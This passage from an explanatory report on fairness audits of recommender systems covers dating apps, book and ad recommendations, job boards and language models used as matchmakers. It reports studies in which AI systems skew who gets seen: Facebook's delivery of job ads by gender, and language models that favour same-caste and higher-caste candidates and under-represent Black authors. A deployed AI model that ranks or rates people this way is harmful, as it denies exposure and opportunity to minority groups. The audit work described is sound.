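If k is below 1, the ratio settles at 0.9^(1 / (1 − k)), which is 0.81 when k is 0.5 and 0.35 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, it keeps falling. The discouraged users who visited a dating app less often had a k of 0.7, so their exposure stopped falling. Rankings with few places can have a much higher k, at least for a while.

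A feedback loop can produce inequality without an initial bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) models a recommender with two groups of users that settles into an unequal state even though neither group was under-represented at the start. Users' own reactions can also produce inequality. *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating* (2026) models how often men and women make the first move, and finds that the gap can widen even when both respond to experience by the same rule and no outside pressure persists. Both results come from models, so they show what can happen without establishing that it does on a given app. Still, they mean that an unequal outcome is weak evidence of an original prejudice.

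Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated feedback loops by repeatedly retraining recommendation systems on data from online shopping and music streaming. As simulated users relied more on recommendations, each user's choices could become more varied while total demand often concentrated on popular items. An auditor who checked only whether each user saw a varied list could miss that concentration.

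### What random displays can repair

Suppose the app with the short memory chooses 10% of its displays at random. The minority gets a fifth of those, or 2% of all displays, but its share of the ranked displays stays close to zero, because six or seven random displays per member each round are too few to learn from. If the app also starts keeping its records, that share rises to about 6% after ten rounds and 9% after twenty. Random displays help mainly when the system keeps the data from them.

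With perfect predictions, viewers would like about 28% of the profiles in a sorted top ten and just under 20% of random ones, so replacing a tenth of the displays with random ones would lower the overall like rate by only about 1 point. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) suggests exploring more where the system is uncertain, which would direct more of the extra displays to people with short records without needing group labels. In a large system, Kawamura and colleagues expect the random displays to come from the candidates that the fast first stage has selected, so anyone it leaves out would remain unseen.

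### Popularity on a dating site

Popularity bias means that a system recommends popular people or items disproportionately often. In *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, Celdir, Cho and Hwang (2024) found this bias on a major South Korean dating platform, where a user's chance of being recommended increased significantly with popularity. They then modelled the site as a three-stage game in which the platform recommends people, users decide whom to message, and recipients decide which messages to accept.

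In the model, the company's aim of earning revenue did not necessarily conflict with producing matches for its users. The recommendations that earned the most revenue favoured popular users more than the ones that produced the most matches did. But when reading messages took users little effort, recommendations without popularity bias produced less revenue and fewer matches. Recommending popular people helped only as long as they did not become "out of reach" for the users who saw them. Celdir and colleagues checked these results by simulating the platform with a machine-learning model of its users' behaviour, not by changing the live site.

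Their study concerns popularity, not ethnicity, but where a minority gets fewer likes, a company could widen the exposure gap simply by trying to arrange more matches. The total number of matches also doesn't measure how they are distributed, since it can rise while the least popular users get none.

But platforms can reduce popularity bias. Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two‐Sided Matching*, used an economic model of matching to modify a dating platform's recommendations. In a large field experiment, this reduced the inequality. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss a simpler limit, under which the app may show Farah to Ben only if it also shows Ben to Farah. If each user sees at most ten profiles, nobody can appear on more than ten lists, though the least popular users may still appear on none.

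### When biased ratings change the people rated

The loops described so far affect the information a system has about people, but ratings can also change how people behave. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, modelled a platform with 40 service providers, half of them from a marginalised group. A customer chooses from a short list, knowing each provider's rating but not their group. The chosen provider then makes a high or low effort, and the customer rates it as good or bad. The bias enters at this last step, where a fraction of marginalised providers who made a high effort still get a bad rating.

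Each job brings in 1.2 units of income, and high effort costs 1 unit per job. A hard-working provider therefore keeps 0.2 per job and a lazy one 1.2, so high effort pays only if it brings in six times as many jobs. The dominant group's ratings are accurate, so their good rating must attract six times as many customers as a bad one. If 30% of marginalised providers' good work gets a bad rating, their good rating must attract about eight times as many customers as a bad one, since 0.7 × 8.1 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 6.

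The simulations produced three outcomes. If neither the platform nor its customers took account of ratings, neither group of providers made much effort. With a list of ten, a 30% rating bias and at least five places guaranteed to well-rated providers, mostly the dominant group worked hard. When all ten places went to well-rated providers, both groups worked hard. The middle outcome can mislead auditors. The marginalised providers' service is worse there, so their low ratings look largely accurate, even though the only difference built into the simulation is how customers rate the two groups.

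Filling the list with well-rated providers does not remove the unfairness. In a version with 20 places and a 15% rating bias, favouring good ratings more strongly kept improving the service customers received, but beyond a certain point it reduced the marginalised group's income relative to the other group's. Reserving some of the well-rated places for marginalised providers largely removed this conflict. The best number to reserve was three when the bias was 15% and nine when it was 50%. Customers' service hardly changed, because the reserved places also went to well-rated people. Even when the platform knew only that the bias was between 0 and 70%, reserving places gave fairer results than doing nothing.

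These results come from a small simulated market in which no provider leaves and a rating depends only on the latest job, so real platforms should not copy the exact numbers of reserved places. The mechanism is more general, since it requires only that effort is a burden to providers and that ratings reward one group's effort less reliably.

### Readers, authors and different algorithms

An earlier study of books, *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2018), shows that the same records can lead to quite different recommendations. It combined data from Amazon and the reading sites BookCrossing and GoodReads with library records of authors' gender. Ekstrand and Kluver drew 1,000 users from each set of user records, trained common collaborative-filtering algorithms on all the data and generated 50 recommendations for each user. Some algorithms used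 every recorded interaction, and others used only star ratings. The table compares the average share of women authors in users' histories with the range of average shares in the algorithms' recommendations, counting only books whose author's gender was known.

| Data | Women authors in users' histories | Women authors in recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all interactions | 39% | 37–40% |
| BookCrossing, all interactions | 41% | 39–45% |
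| GoodReads, all interactions | 45% | 42–49% |
| Amazon, star ratings | 39% | 33–38% |
| BookCrossing, star ratings | 41% | 39–43% |
| GoodReads, star ratings | 45% | 36–40% |

The star-rating rows leave out one algorithm that failed on BookCrossing. It had too little data to tell readers apart, so it gave everyone nearly the same list, with only 69 different books in 50,000 recommendations. Books by women made up 29% of its recommendations, a far smaller share than in the readers' own choices.

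Averages can hide what happens to individual readers. An algorithm that gave everyone a list with 45% women would match the GoodReads average while ignoring everybody's tastes. Ekstrand and Kluver therefore fitted the relationship

log-odds of women in the list = b + s × log-odds of women in the history,

where log-odds means the logarithm of the odds. If b is 0 and s is 1, each list matches its reader. If s is 0.5, a reader whose history is 80% women gets a list with 67%. Most algorithms that used all interactions had an s above 0.5. Those that used star ratings responded less to individual readers and had a negative b, so a reader with a perfectly balanced history would get more men than women.

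The library data did not give the author's gender for about two-thirds of the GoodReads books, and the gender shares could change if those books differ from the rest. But the comparison used the same readers and books for every algorithm, so readers' tastes alone could not explain differences in the recommendations.

### Measurements from live platforms

In advertising, researchers can directly observe a gap in users' choices becoming a gap in exposure. Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, ran 24 Instagram advertisements for wedding photographers, which 34,419 people saw. The paired photographs were similar except for the models' skin tone. Viewers liked each version about 18% of the time when they saw the full photographs. When cropping made skin fill more of the picture, they liked 30.8% of the photographs with lighter-skinned models and 24.1% of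 those with darker-skinned models.

The researchers also let a tool from Instagram's owner, Meta, divide one budget between lighter and darker photographs. It spent roughly 64% on the lighter ones. The gap in like rates was wider for cropped photographs, but dividing the budget in proportion to even those rates would have given the lighter ones 56%, so the tool enlarged the gap. The like rates themselves partly reflect Meta's choice of who saw each advertisement. Men made up 60% of viewers for the cropped lighter photographs and 47% for the cropped darker ones. Adjusting for viewers' sex and age reduced the extra penalty for darker skin in cropped photographs from 6.4 to 5.6 percentage points, but other differences between the audiences may remain.

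On the social network Bluesky, anyone can publish a feed with its own ranking method. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, looked for posts with identical text by different authors that competed for the same feed's top 50 at about the same time. They found 64,853 such sets across 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 while another did not. When one author had appeared in the feed before and the other had not, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time.

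A feedback loop would produce this pattern, and differences in the text can't explain it because the wording was identical. But the feeds' methods are mostly secret, and a feed that accepts posts only from a fixed list of accounts would show the same pattern without learning from likes. The study also measures a disadvantage for newcomers, not for an ethnic group, though a group that joins a platform late would suffer more from it.

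A system can add a skew before it sees any users' choices. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested three large language models outside a live feed, asking them to pick ten posts out of 100. The experiment used copies of 10,000 real posts by 1,000 people who had reported their own age, race and other characteristics. Given only the text, all three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and on average they over-represented people aged 65 and over by 3.5 points. The models strongly favoured news and social issues, which made up 49% of the oldest group's posts and 15% of the youngest group's. The gaps generally widened when the models were also shown each post's likes and each author's follower count, which partly reflect the audience's past behaviour. Adding the authors' characteristics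 changed little.

### Amplification compared with what?

All these findings depend on a baseline. Suppose an app gives a minority 12% of its places. The minority makes up 20% of the members, and viewers like 18% of minority profiles and 20% of majority profiles. Minority members have been active recently 80% as often as other members. Thirty percent of viewers have said they want to see only majority profiles, and the rest have no preference. Individual appeal varies by 5 points, as before.

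| Baseline | Minority's share under it | The app's 12% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.0% | 40% lower |
| Most recently active first | 16.7% | 28% lower |
| In proportion to like rates | 18.4% | 35% lower |
| Stated preferences | 14.0% | 14% lower |
| Sorted by true like rates | 10.6% | 13% higher |

The app greatly reduces the minority's exposure compared with random order but slightly increases it compared with a perfect ranking of the same candidates, so a critic and the company could report opposite effects and both be correct.

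Comparing a ranking with random order measures the combined effect of users' preferences and the system, so almost any personalised ranking will show a difference. Random order is the natural baseline for someone who thinks members deserve equal exposure, but it cannot separate what the system added from what users wanted.

Studies of social media often use a chronological feed as the baseline because platforms can offer one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Twitter and outside academics randomly assigned about two million users to a feed with the newest posts first. Compared with that feed, the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies the same comparison to X and warns that what an account does in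 one feed may affect what it sees in the other. The chronological baseline is also not neutral. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) explains that the accounts a user follows are visible in a chronological feed in proportion to how much they post. A group that posts less, or has fewer followers because of past rankings, therefore starts with a disadvantage that is built into the baseline.

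Other studies compare a feed with outside data or with what the same accounts saw earlier. An audit of 70 million ranking events on LinkedIn, described in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), compared each industry's share of posts with its share of American employment. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses as its baseline how often automated accounts saw videos matching their interests before TikTok had adapted to them. The employment baseline doesn't separate the effect of ranking from differences in who chooses to post. The TikTok baseline isolates the effect of personalisation, but leaves out any skew already present in what new accounts see.

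In the book data, whether an algorithm appears to over-represent or under-represent women authors depends on the baseline. One algorithm that used all GoodReads interactions recommended 43.7% women authors. Women wrote 22.7% of the Library of Congress books whose author's gender is known, so by that standard the algorithm nearly doubled their share. They wrote 37.7% of the books that GoodReads users had recorded, but their books made up 44.8% of the average user's history and 48.2% of all interactions. Compared with either of the last two figures, the algorithm slightly under-represented women.

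*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) found similar disagreements in six months of records from 1,583 user profiles on a single news app. Among users with enough data, clicks were concentrated on fewer news categories than the recommendations were. Measured against clicks, the app was therefore broadening what people saw, but those clicks only partly matched users' stated interests. The recommendations also explained little of what people read. A day's list contained the article a user clicked 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for articles drawn from the same day's pool. Many clicks came through headlines, search or other parts of the app, so an audit of the recommendation list alone would have missed much of users' exposure.

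For the question of what a system adds to users' preferences, like rates are the most relevant baseline, but they must come from random displays. The longer a loop has run, the more innocent the current ranking will look beside like rates from an ordinary log. Even with sound like rates, sharing places in proportion to them and sorting by them give very different answers. An auditor can report both. In the earlier example of a weak model, the steps would be:

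| Step | Minority's share | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.0% | – |
| Places in proportion to like rates | 18.4% | −1.6 points |
| Top ten by true like rates | 10.6% | −7.8 points |
| Top ten by the model's predictions | 3.0% | −7.6 points |

Users' preferences account directly for less than a tenth of the 17-point shortfall. Nearly half comes from the decision to give every place to the highest-ranked candidates, and the rest from how little information the model has about individuals. The third row requires an estimate of how much candidates' true like rates vary, which random displays can also provide. After 64 random displays each, the raw like rates in this example would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Half of the variance would be due to chance, and removing it leaves the true standard deviation of 5 points.

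## Auditing a system from outside, including language models used as matchmakers

Separating users' preferences from the effect of a ranking requires random displays and a full log, and outsiders seldom have either. They can still give a system two inputs that differ in one attribute and compare the outputs. Edelman and colleagues used this method to test human hosts, varying the names on otherwise identical guest accounts, and it also works on software.

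Suppose an auditor puts two profiles on a dating app, with the same age, district, job and text but different ethnicities. Likes are the easiest thing to count, but a gap could come from the ranking, the viewers or both. To isolate the ranking, the auditor needs to set up viewer accounts and record how often each profile appears in their lists. The recording should start as soon as the profiles go live. A difference on the first day can't be a reaction to how users treated these two profiles, although it may reflect how users treated similar people in the past.

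The auditor also needs a control pair of identical profiles, because rankings change from hour to hour for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. If the suggestions sent to the control pair overlap by 90%, and those sent to the pair with different ethnicities overlap by 87%, ethnicity accounts for only about 3 points of the second pair's 13-point difference.

Language models are easier to test than dating apps because an auditor can send a model the same profile thousands of times without wasting real users' time on fake profiles.

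### The caste audit

Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima Alunty*, ran such a test on five language models. They took 100 men's and 100 women's profiles from Shaadi.com, an Indian matrimonial site, and varied only the caste label and income in each. The five labels were the four traditional ranks (Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra) and Dalit, the group that the caste system places below all four and long treated as "untouchable". The five incomes ranged from 2–4 lakh rupees a year to 50–75 lakh (a lakh is 100,000). Each model rated every version from the viewpoint of a possible spouse from each of the five castes, scoring social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability from 1 to 10. This produced 25,000 evaluations per model.

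The table shows estimated social acceptance scores from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano for candidates who differ only in caste. The general level of the scores depends on the reference profile, so only the differences between them matter.

| Viewpoint | Brahmin candidate | Kshatriya | Vaishya | Shudra | Dalit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin man | 9.76 | 7.08 | 6.90 | 6.56 | 6.45 |
| Dalit man | 5.76 | 6.10 | 6.11 | 6.67 | 9.57 |
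| Brahmin woman | 8.18 | 5.35 | 4.94 | 4.54 | 4.11 |
| Dalit woman | 4.19 | 4.53 | 4.36 | 4.64 | 8.23 |

A candidate of the evaluator's own caste always scores highest, by a wide margin. Scores for other candidates mostly fall with caste distance, the number of ranks between the two people, but higher-caste candidates tend to score above lower-caste ones at the same distance. A Vaishya man is two ranks away from both Brahmins and Dalits, but from his viewpoint the model gives a Brahmin woman 7.42 and a Dalit woman 6.77. Across the five models, the higher-caste candidate scored higher in 88 of 120 such comparisons.

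Naik and colleagues write that same-caste ratings were up to about 30% higher than ratings across castes. They seem to mean 30% of the ten-point scale, since the largest same-caste advantage in their results, averaged over the three questions, is 3 points. The next table gives this average advantage for each model, calculated from their figures. Each cell gives the number for women candidates first, then the number for men.

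| Model | Same-caste advantage | Dalit candidates compared with the average candidate | Part that caste distance explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 / 3.0 | −0.51 / −0.60 | −0.26 / −0.30 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.2 / 2.5 | −0.09 / −0.35 | −0.10 / −0.10 |
| Llama 4 | 1.6 / 1.4 | −0.45 / −0.39 | −0.15 / −0.12 |
| BharatGPT | 0.4 / 0.5 | −0.33 / −0.24 | −0.14 / −0.08 |
| Qwen2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | −0.33 / −0.40 | −0.05 / −0.06 |

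The last column is needed because Dalits are at one end of the hierarchy. They are on average 2 ranks away from the five evaluators, compared with 1.6 for all candidates, so a penalty for distance alone would lower their scores. Distance explains the whole shortfall in GPT-5-nano's ratings of women. In every other case a further penalty remains, and it is usually larger than the part due to distance. Brahmins are at the other end and lose as much from distance, which helps to explain why they got no consistent advantage overall.

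The two small models behaved differently from the other three. Qwen2 hardly distinguished same-caste matches from others, but rated Dalit candidates lower whatever the evaluator's caste. BharatGPT, which was trained for Indian languages and settings, scored all candidates about a point lower when the prompt named a Dalit evaluator. Training a model on local material evidently does not remove caste from its ratings. Naik and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to relate two castes, but the five models differ in too many other ways to test this.

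Income mattered less than caste, except in GPT-5-nano's ratings of marital stability from women's viewpoints. In those ratings, moving a man from the highest income bracket to the lowest lowered his rating by 1.11 points, while changing his caste from Brahmin to Kshatriya lowered his rating with a Brahmin woman by 0.95. The same changes lowered his social acceptance rating by 0.47 and 2.83 points, respectively. Naik and colleagues write that the caste penalty shrinks slightly at higher incomes, but their regression table shows the reverse. For men's social acceptance, each rank of caste distance lowered the rating by 1.15 points in the highest income bracket and 0.98 in the lowest.

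### Describing a prejudice or recommending by it

The prompt makes these results easy to overinterpret. Naik and colleagues requested ratings from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste who is "open to love but comes from a traditional family". Only about 5% of marriages in India crossed caste lines, according to a 2012 survey they cite. A sociologist asked how such a family would receive a Dalit son-in-law might well answer "badly" without approving, and the question about social acceptance is close to a request for this kind of prediction. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the viewpoint from bias the model would show without it.

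In one test, the researchers told Llama 4 and BharatGPT to avoid prejudice, ignore caste labels and refuse to adopt biased viewpoints, then repeated the audit. Llama 4's same-caste advantage fell from 1.61 to 1.08 points for women candidates and from 1.41 to 0.93 for men. BharatGPT's fell from 0.53 to 0.16 for men but did not change for women. The rest of the prompt still supplied the caste and the traditional family, so the models had two conflicting instructions. The remaining advantage may reflect only that they partly followed each, rather than a bias of their own.

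A better design would vary the viewpoint and the task separately. An auditor could show a model two men who differ only in caste, one Brahmin and one Dalit, and have it choose one for a Brahmin woman. The invented percentages below give the share of trials in which the model picks the Brahmin.

| Instruction | A model that only describes | A model that recommends by caste |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which man her traditional family would prefer | 90% | 90% |
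| Choose whom to introduce; she and her family say caste does not matter | 50% | 70% |
| Choose whom to introduce; the prompt omits her caste and family | 50% | 65% |

The two models give indistinguishable results under the first instruction, which is the only one that resembles the published audit, but different results under the other two. With 1,000 different pairs of profiles, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so even a modest preference would be visible. The auditor should swap the order of the two men in half the trials, in case the model favours whichever comes first. Repeating the test with surnames that suggest a caste, instead of the labels, would also help, since a model may answer more cautiously when it sees an explicit label.

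The first instruction can also be made more informative by having the model predict what share of families would accept a particular match, instead of scoring social acceptance out of ten. A survey could estimate that share, whereas the score has no correct value. If the model predicted 10% and the survey found 30%, the model would be exaggerating the prejudice it was supposed to describe.

For a matchmaking service, however, an accurate description can do the same harm as a biased recommendation. Suppose an app sorted candidates for a Brahmin woman by GPT-5-nano's average score from a Brahmin woman's viewpoint. It would show her a Brahmin man in the lowest income bracket (6.99) before an otherwise identical Kshatriya man in the highest (5.65). If she had never said she cared about caste, the app would have assigned her a preference because of her own caste.

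All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the models that services use now. Naik and colleagues have published their set of profiles, which makes it easy to repeat the audit on a newer model. A repeat audit should keep the original prompt for comparison and add the other two kinds of instruction.

### AI matchmakers in 2026

The audit shows how models respond to a researcher's prompt, but not whether any dating service uses such a prompt or how much weight a service gives the answer. But more services are adopting AI, and Marketplace's *Can AI help people find love?* (2026) describes the dating industry in December 2026 as going through an "AI shakeup".

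South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) gives a closer view of Known, an app newer than Hinge and Grindr. A San Francisco woman talked to its AI voice for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, education, past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later she got one match, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other. She declined the meeting, which would have cost US$15.

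The summary gives a user more information than a swiping app usually does, but it is a poor basis for an audit. It covers the person the system chose but not those it passed over. A language model can also write plausible reasons for a match whether or not those reasons affected the choice.

Testing such a service with paired profiles would be slow. Suppose 20% of one profile's matches come from a minority but only 10% of the other's do. By the formula used earlier for like rates, an auditor would need about 196 matches per profile to detect the difference. At one match every three weeks, the test would take about 11 years. The auditor could instead create 196 accounts of each kind, but then nearly 400 real people would be matched with fake profiles, and some might pay for the date. A company that wanted an outside check could avoid both problems by letting auditors run invented members through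 a copy of its system.

### Job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn

Outsiders have tested job advertising much more thoroughly, because anyone can buy an advertisement and read the platform's report on who saw it. The advertiser sets an audience and a budget. When someone in that audience opens the site, the platform runs an automatic auction that combines each advertiser's bid with a prediction of how relevant the advertisement is to that person.

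In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook at the same time, with the same target audience and budget for each. The people shown the lumber job advertisements were over 90% male and over 70% white. The people shown the janitor job advertisements were over 65% female and over 75% Black.

Running the advertisements side by side rules out an explanation that applies to many simpler tests, which is that women cost more to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found that fewer women than men saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology because advertisers value young women highly as an audience, which raises the price of reaching them. A system that merely buys the cheapest views will then show the advertisement mostly to men. But a higher price for women's attention would affect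 advertisements for lumber jobs and janitor jobs alike, so it can't explain why one is shown mostly to men and the other mostly to women.

Ali and colleagues also checked whether the skew came from the people who saw the advertisements. They compared pictures stereotypically of interest to men or women, and made copies so transparent that viewers saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the invisible "masculine" pictures to an audience of about 60% men and the invisible "feminine" ones to about 45% men. In another test, they swapped the pictures between a bodybuilding advertisement and a cosmetics advertisement after six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

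So Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself, before viewers could respond. The people who saw these advertisements therefore did not cause the bias, but Facebook's users in general may have, because the software had presumably learned from earlier users which pictures men and women click on.

A platform could still reply that men are more often qualified for lumber work. This reply has some legal weight because American law lets employers prefer people with a genuine qualification for a job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) answered it in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing job openings that need similar qualifications at employers whose workforces differ.

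| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 18% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewellers) |

The Domino's figure comes from a British company report, although the advertisement was for North Carolina, but the direction is probably the same there.

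LinkedIn tells advertisers the county of the people who saw an advertisement, but not their sex. Imana and colleagues therefore used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience with only men from half the counties and only women from the other half, so they could infer a viewer's sex from the county. The method needs no fake accounts, which most platforms forbid. The study cost nearly $5,000.

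For each pair, they compared the share of women among the people who saw the two advertisements, s₁ and s₂:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s is the share of women in both audiences together and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. A z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. On Facebook, all nine runs (three for each pair) were significant, and the employer with more women always had the more female audience. For the sales jobs z was at least 11. On LinkedIn only one run in nine passed the threshold, and only just. Even if LinkedIn treated each pair identically, there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result in nine.

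That LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it may appear. In one run, women made up 233 of the 474 views of the Domino's advertisement for which the county revealed the viewer's sex, and 232 of the 426 for Instacart. That is 49.2% against 54.5%, and

z = 0.053 / 0.033 = 1.6,

which is not significant. But the margin of error is 6.5 points, so the true gap could be anything from slightly below zero to almost 12 points. In the same run, the jeweller's audience was 6 points less female than the car dealer's, the opposite of the stereotype, so there is no sign of a consistent pattern. The study shows that LinkedIn's skew, if it has one, is much smaller than Facebook's. LinkedIn also hides counties where only one or two people saw the advertisement, which removed 31 to 44% of the views in that run.

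Part of Facebook's skew came from the setting the advertiser chose. The first runs used a setting that shows the advertisement to people likely to act on it, as an employer who wants applicants would. With a setting that shows it to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but were still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. Facebook therefore can't attribute the whole skew to employers' choice of setting.

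The design doesn't rule out a difference in interest between men and women. They may be equally qualified to deliver pizza and groceries, yet women may click more often on Instacart's advertisement, perhaps because they know other women who work there. Facebook's skew would then reflect an accurate prediction of users' choices. Imana and colleagues would not accept this as an excuse, because a tendency to click is not a qualification. But that doesn't settle who caused the skew. To find out, someone would have to show both advertisements to a random audience and compare men's and women's clicks, which an ordinary advertiser can't arrange.

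### The Dutch and French decisions

European equality bodies have reached findings against Facebook on simpler evidence. The campaign group Global Witness posted real job advertisements in several countries, specifying only that they go to adults who lived in a country or had recently been there. Facebook then chose the users it predicted were most likely to click, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023). In the Netherlands, Ekklesia reports, 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women, and 79% of those who saw one for a chef were men. Across six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic job ads, and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads. In an earlier British test by Global Witness, men made up 96% of the audience for mechanic ads and 75% for pilot ads.

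The comparison between jobs is again the most useful evidence, because if more women than men had been online, the chef's advertisement would have gone mainly to women too. But Global Witness did not control for qualifications or interest, so its figures alone can't show that Facebook's software did more than predict clicks correctly.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had earlier ruled on the dating app Breeze, found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex. Prakken d'Oliveira, the claimants' lawyers, set out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The research established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove and failed to. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping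 and to neutralise it.

Users' part in the skew did not count as a defence. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, one reason for concern was that the system learned from clicks, which could reinforce stereotypes if nobody checked it. CNN's Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had acknowledged that a user's gender can be part of the algorithm. If the case went to court, the judges would have to consider the Institute's advisory decision.

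The French Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the Defender recommended measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta disagreed with the decision and said it was assessing its options.

These cases show how useful it can be to an outsider when the burden of proof shifts to the company. Global Witness could measure who saw the advertisements but could not determine why. Meta could have used its own logs to investigate the cause, and it bore the consequences of not giving a convincing answer.

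### Identical job seekers on Chinese job boards

An audit can get closer to the cause of bias if it follows a system from a new user's first visit. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, did this on China's four largest job boards, which together have over 100 million active job seekers a month. They created pairs of job-seeker profiles with the same industry, occupation and city, identical except for the stated gender and a name to match. They recorded the jobs each board recommended before there was any activity on the profiles. Over the next six weeks, they used each profile to apply repeatedly to the top ten jobs on its list, and recorded how the recommendations changed.

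The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, required 0.9% less experience and contained slightly more stereotypically female wording (0.07 standard deviations) than those recommended to men. Requests for patience, care or good looks were more common in advertisements that women saw more often, while words such as "leadership" and "work under pressure" were more common in those men saw more often. The average gaps are small mainly because 87.6% of the advertisements were shown to both profiles and so can't contribute to a difference. Among the other 12.4%, the pay gap is about 0.2 / 0.124 = 1.6%, the gap in experience about 7%, and the gap in female wording nearly 0.6 standard deviations.

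The design also holds occupation constant, so it can't detect steering between occupations. A job board that steered women towards nursing and men towards engineering would pass the audit, because every profile already specified a desired occupation. This is one reason Zhang and Kuhn's figures are so much smaller than the Facebook ones, which compare audiences for different jobs.

The timing of the gaps helps identify their source. Zhang and Kuhn distinguish recommendations based on a profile's content from those based on its owner's past applications or recruiters' responses to it. All the gaps were there at the start, when only the content was available. Since the profiles differed only in gender and name, the boards must have been using one or the other, almost certainly the stated gender, which Chinese law allows. No action by these job seekers or by recruiters who saw their profiles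 could have caused the initial gaps.

Earlier users might have caused the gap, however. If a job board learned which jobs suit which profiles from years of applications and callbacks, its content matching would already reflect the choices of past job seekers and recruiters. Zhang and Kuhn count this as matching by content, and an outside audit can't separate the influence of those choices from the rest. To do that, someone would have to retrain the system without those records and see whether the gap remained.

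Once the profiles began applying, the gap in stereotypically female wording widened, but the other gaps did not. There is evidence that both remaining sources, the profiles' own applications and recruiters' responses, contributed, though it is only suggestive for the recruiters. The boards may have a larger effect on real users. Right after an application, each board suggests seven to fifteen similar jobs, and three of the four boards have a button that applies to all of them at once. The audit did not measure the effect of using this button.

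The profiles had no preferences and applied to whatever was at the top of their lists. Yet an analyst who had only the boards' application logs would find female job seekers applying more often than male ones for jobs that ask for patience and good looks, and could easily mistake this for a difference in what women and men want.

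## Changing the system and testing it again

An operator that finds a gap it cannot justify can change what users see before they choose, correct what the model learns from their choices, or divide the places on each list differently. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze to remove the disadvantage to dark-skinned users but did not say how. The evidence on these methods is limited, since most of it comes from simulations, old datasets and volunteers using mock websites.

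### Removing filters and changing the profile

An ethnicity filter excludes people before the site ranks anyone. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph, 2021) simulates removing such a filter. Its artificial dating site had users of two races, who searched, exchanged messages, formed and ended relationships, and gave up after too many fruitless searches. At first, users could filter on whatever trait mattered most to them. When the site stopped allowing race as a filter, the interracial share of long-term relationships rose from 10.5% to 18.3%, but the total number of relationships fell by almost 20%.

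The rise in the percentage makes the increase in interracial relationships look larger than it was. For every 100 relationships on the old site, the new one had about 80, of which roughly 15 were interracial. That is about four more interracial relationships and 24 fewer between people of the same race. A milder version kept the filter but also showed people who had left their race blank. It raised the interracial share by only 3.4 percentage points, but affected users' satisfaction much less. Removing the filter had less effect when race was correlated with traits that users could still filter on.

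A company that removes a filter should check how its ranking changes afterward. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 viewers excluded group B and the rest liked 20% of its profiles, so each member could expect 140 likes from 700 displays. If the 300 now see group B but like none of its profiles, each member can still expect 140 likes, but from 1,000 displays. Their like rate drops from 20% to 14%, and a system that learns from like rates may start showing them less often.

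Changing the profile page leaves users' filters alone. Ma and Gajos (2022), in *Not Just a Preference*, built a mock dating site and analysed the choices of 1,907 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 15 invented profiles, with Asian, Black and white faces that raters had found about equally attractive. The usual design put the photograph and name first. An alternative began with the person's answers to questions, including some the volunteer cared about, and ended with the photograph and name. These are the like rates among volunteers who said race had not been important to them:

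| | White profiles | Black profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph first | 62% | 58% |
| Photograph last | 66% | 65% |

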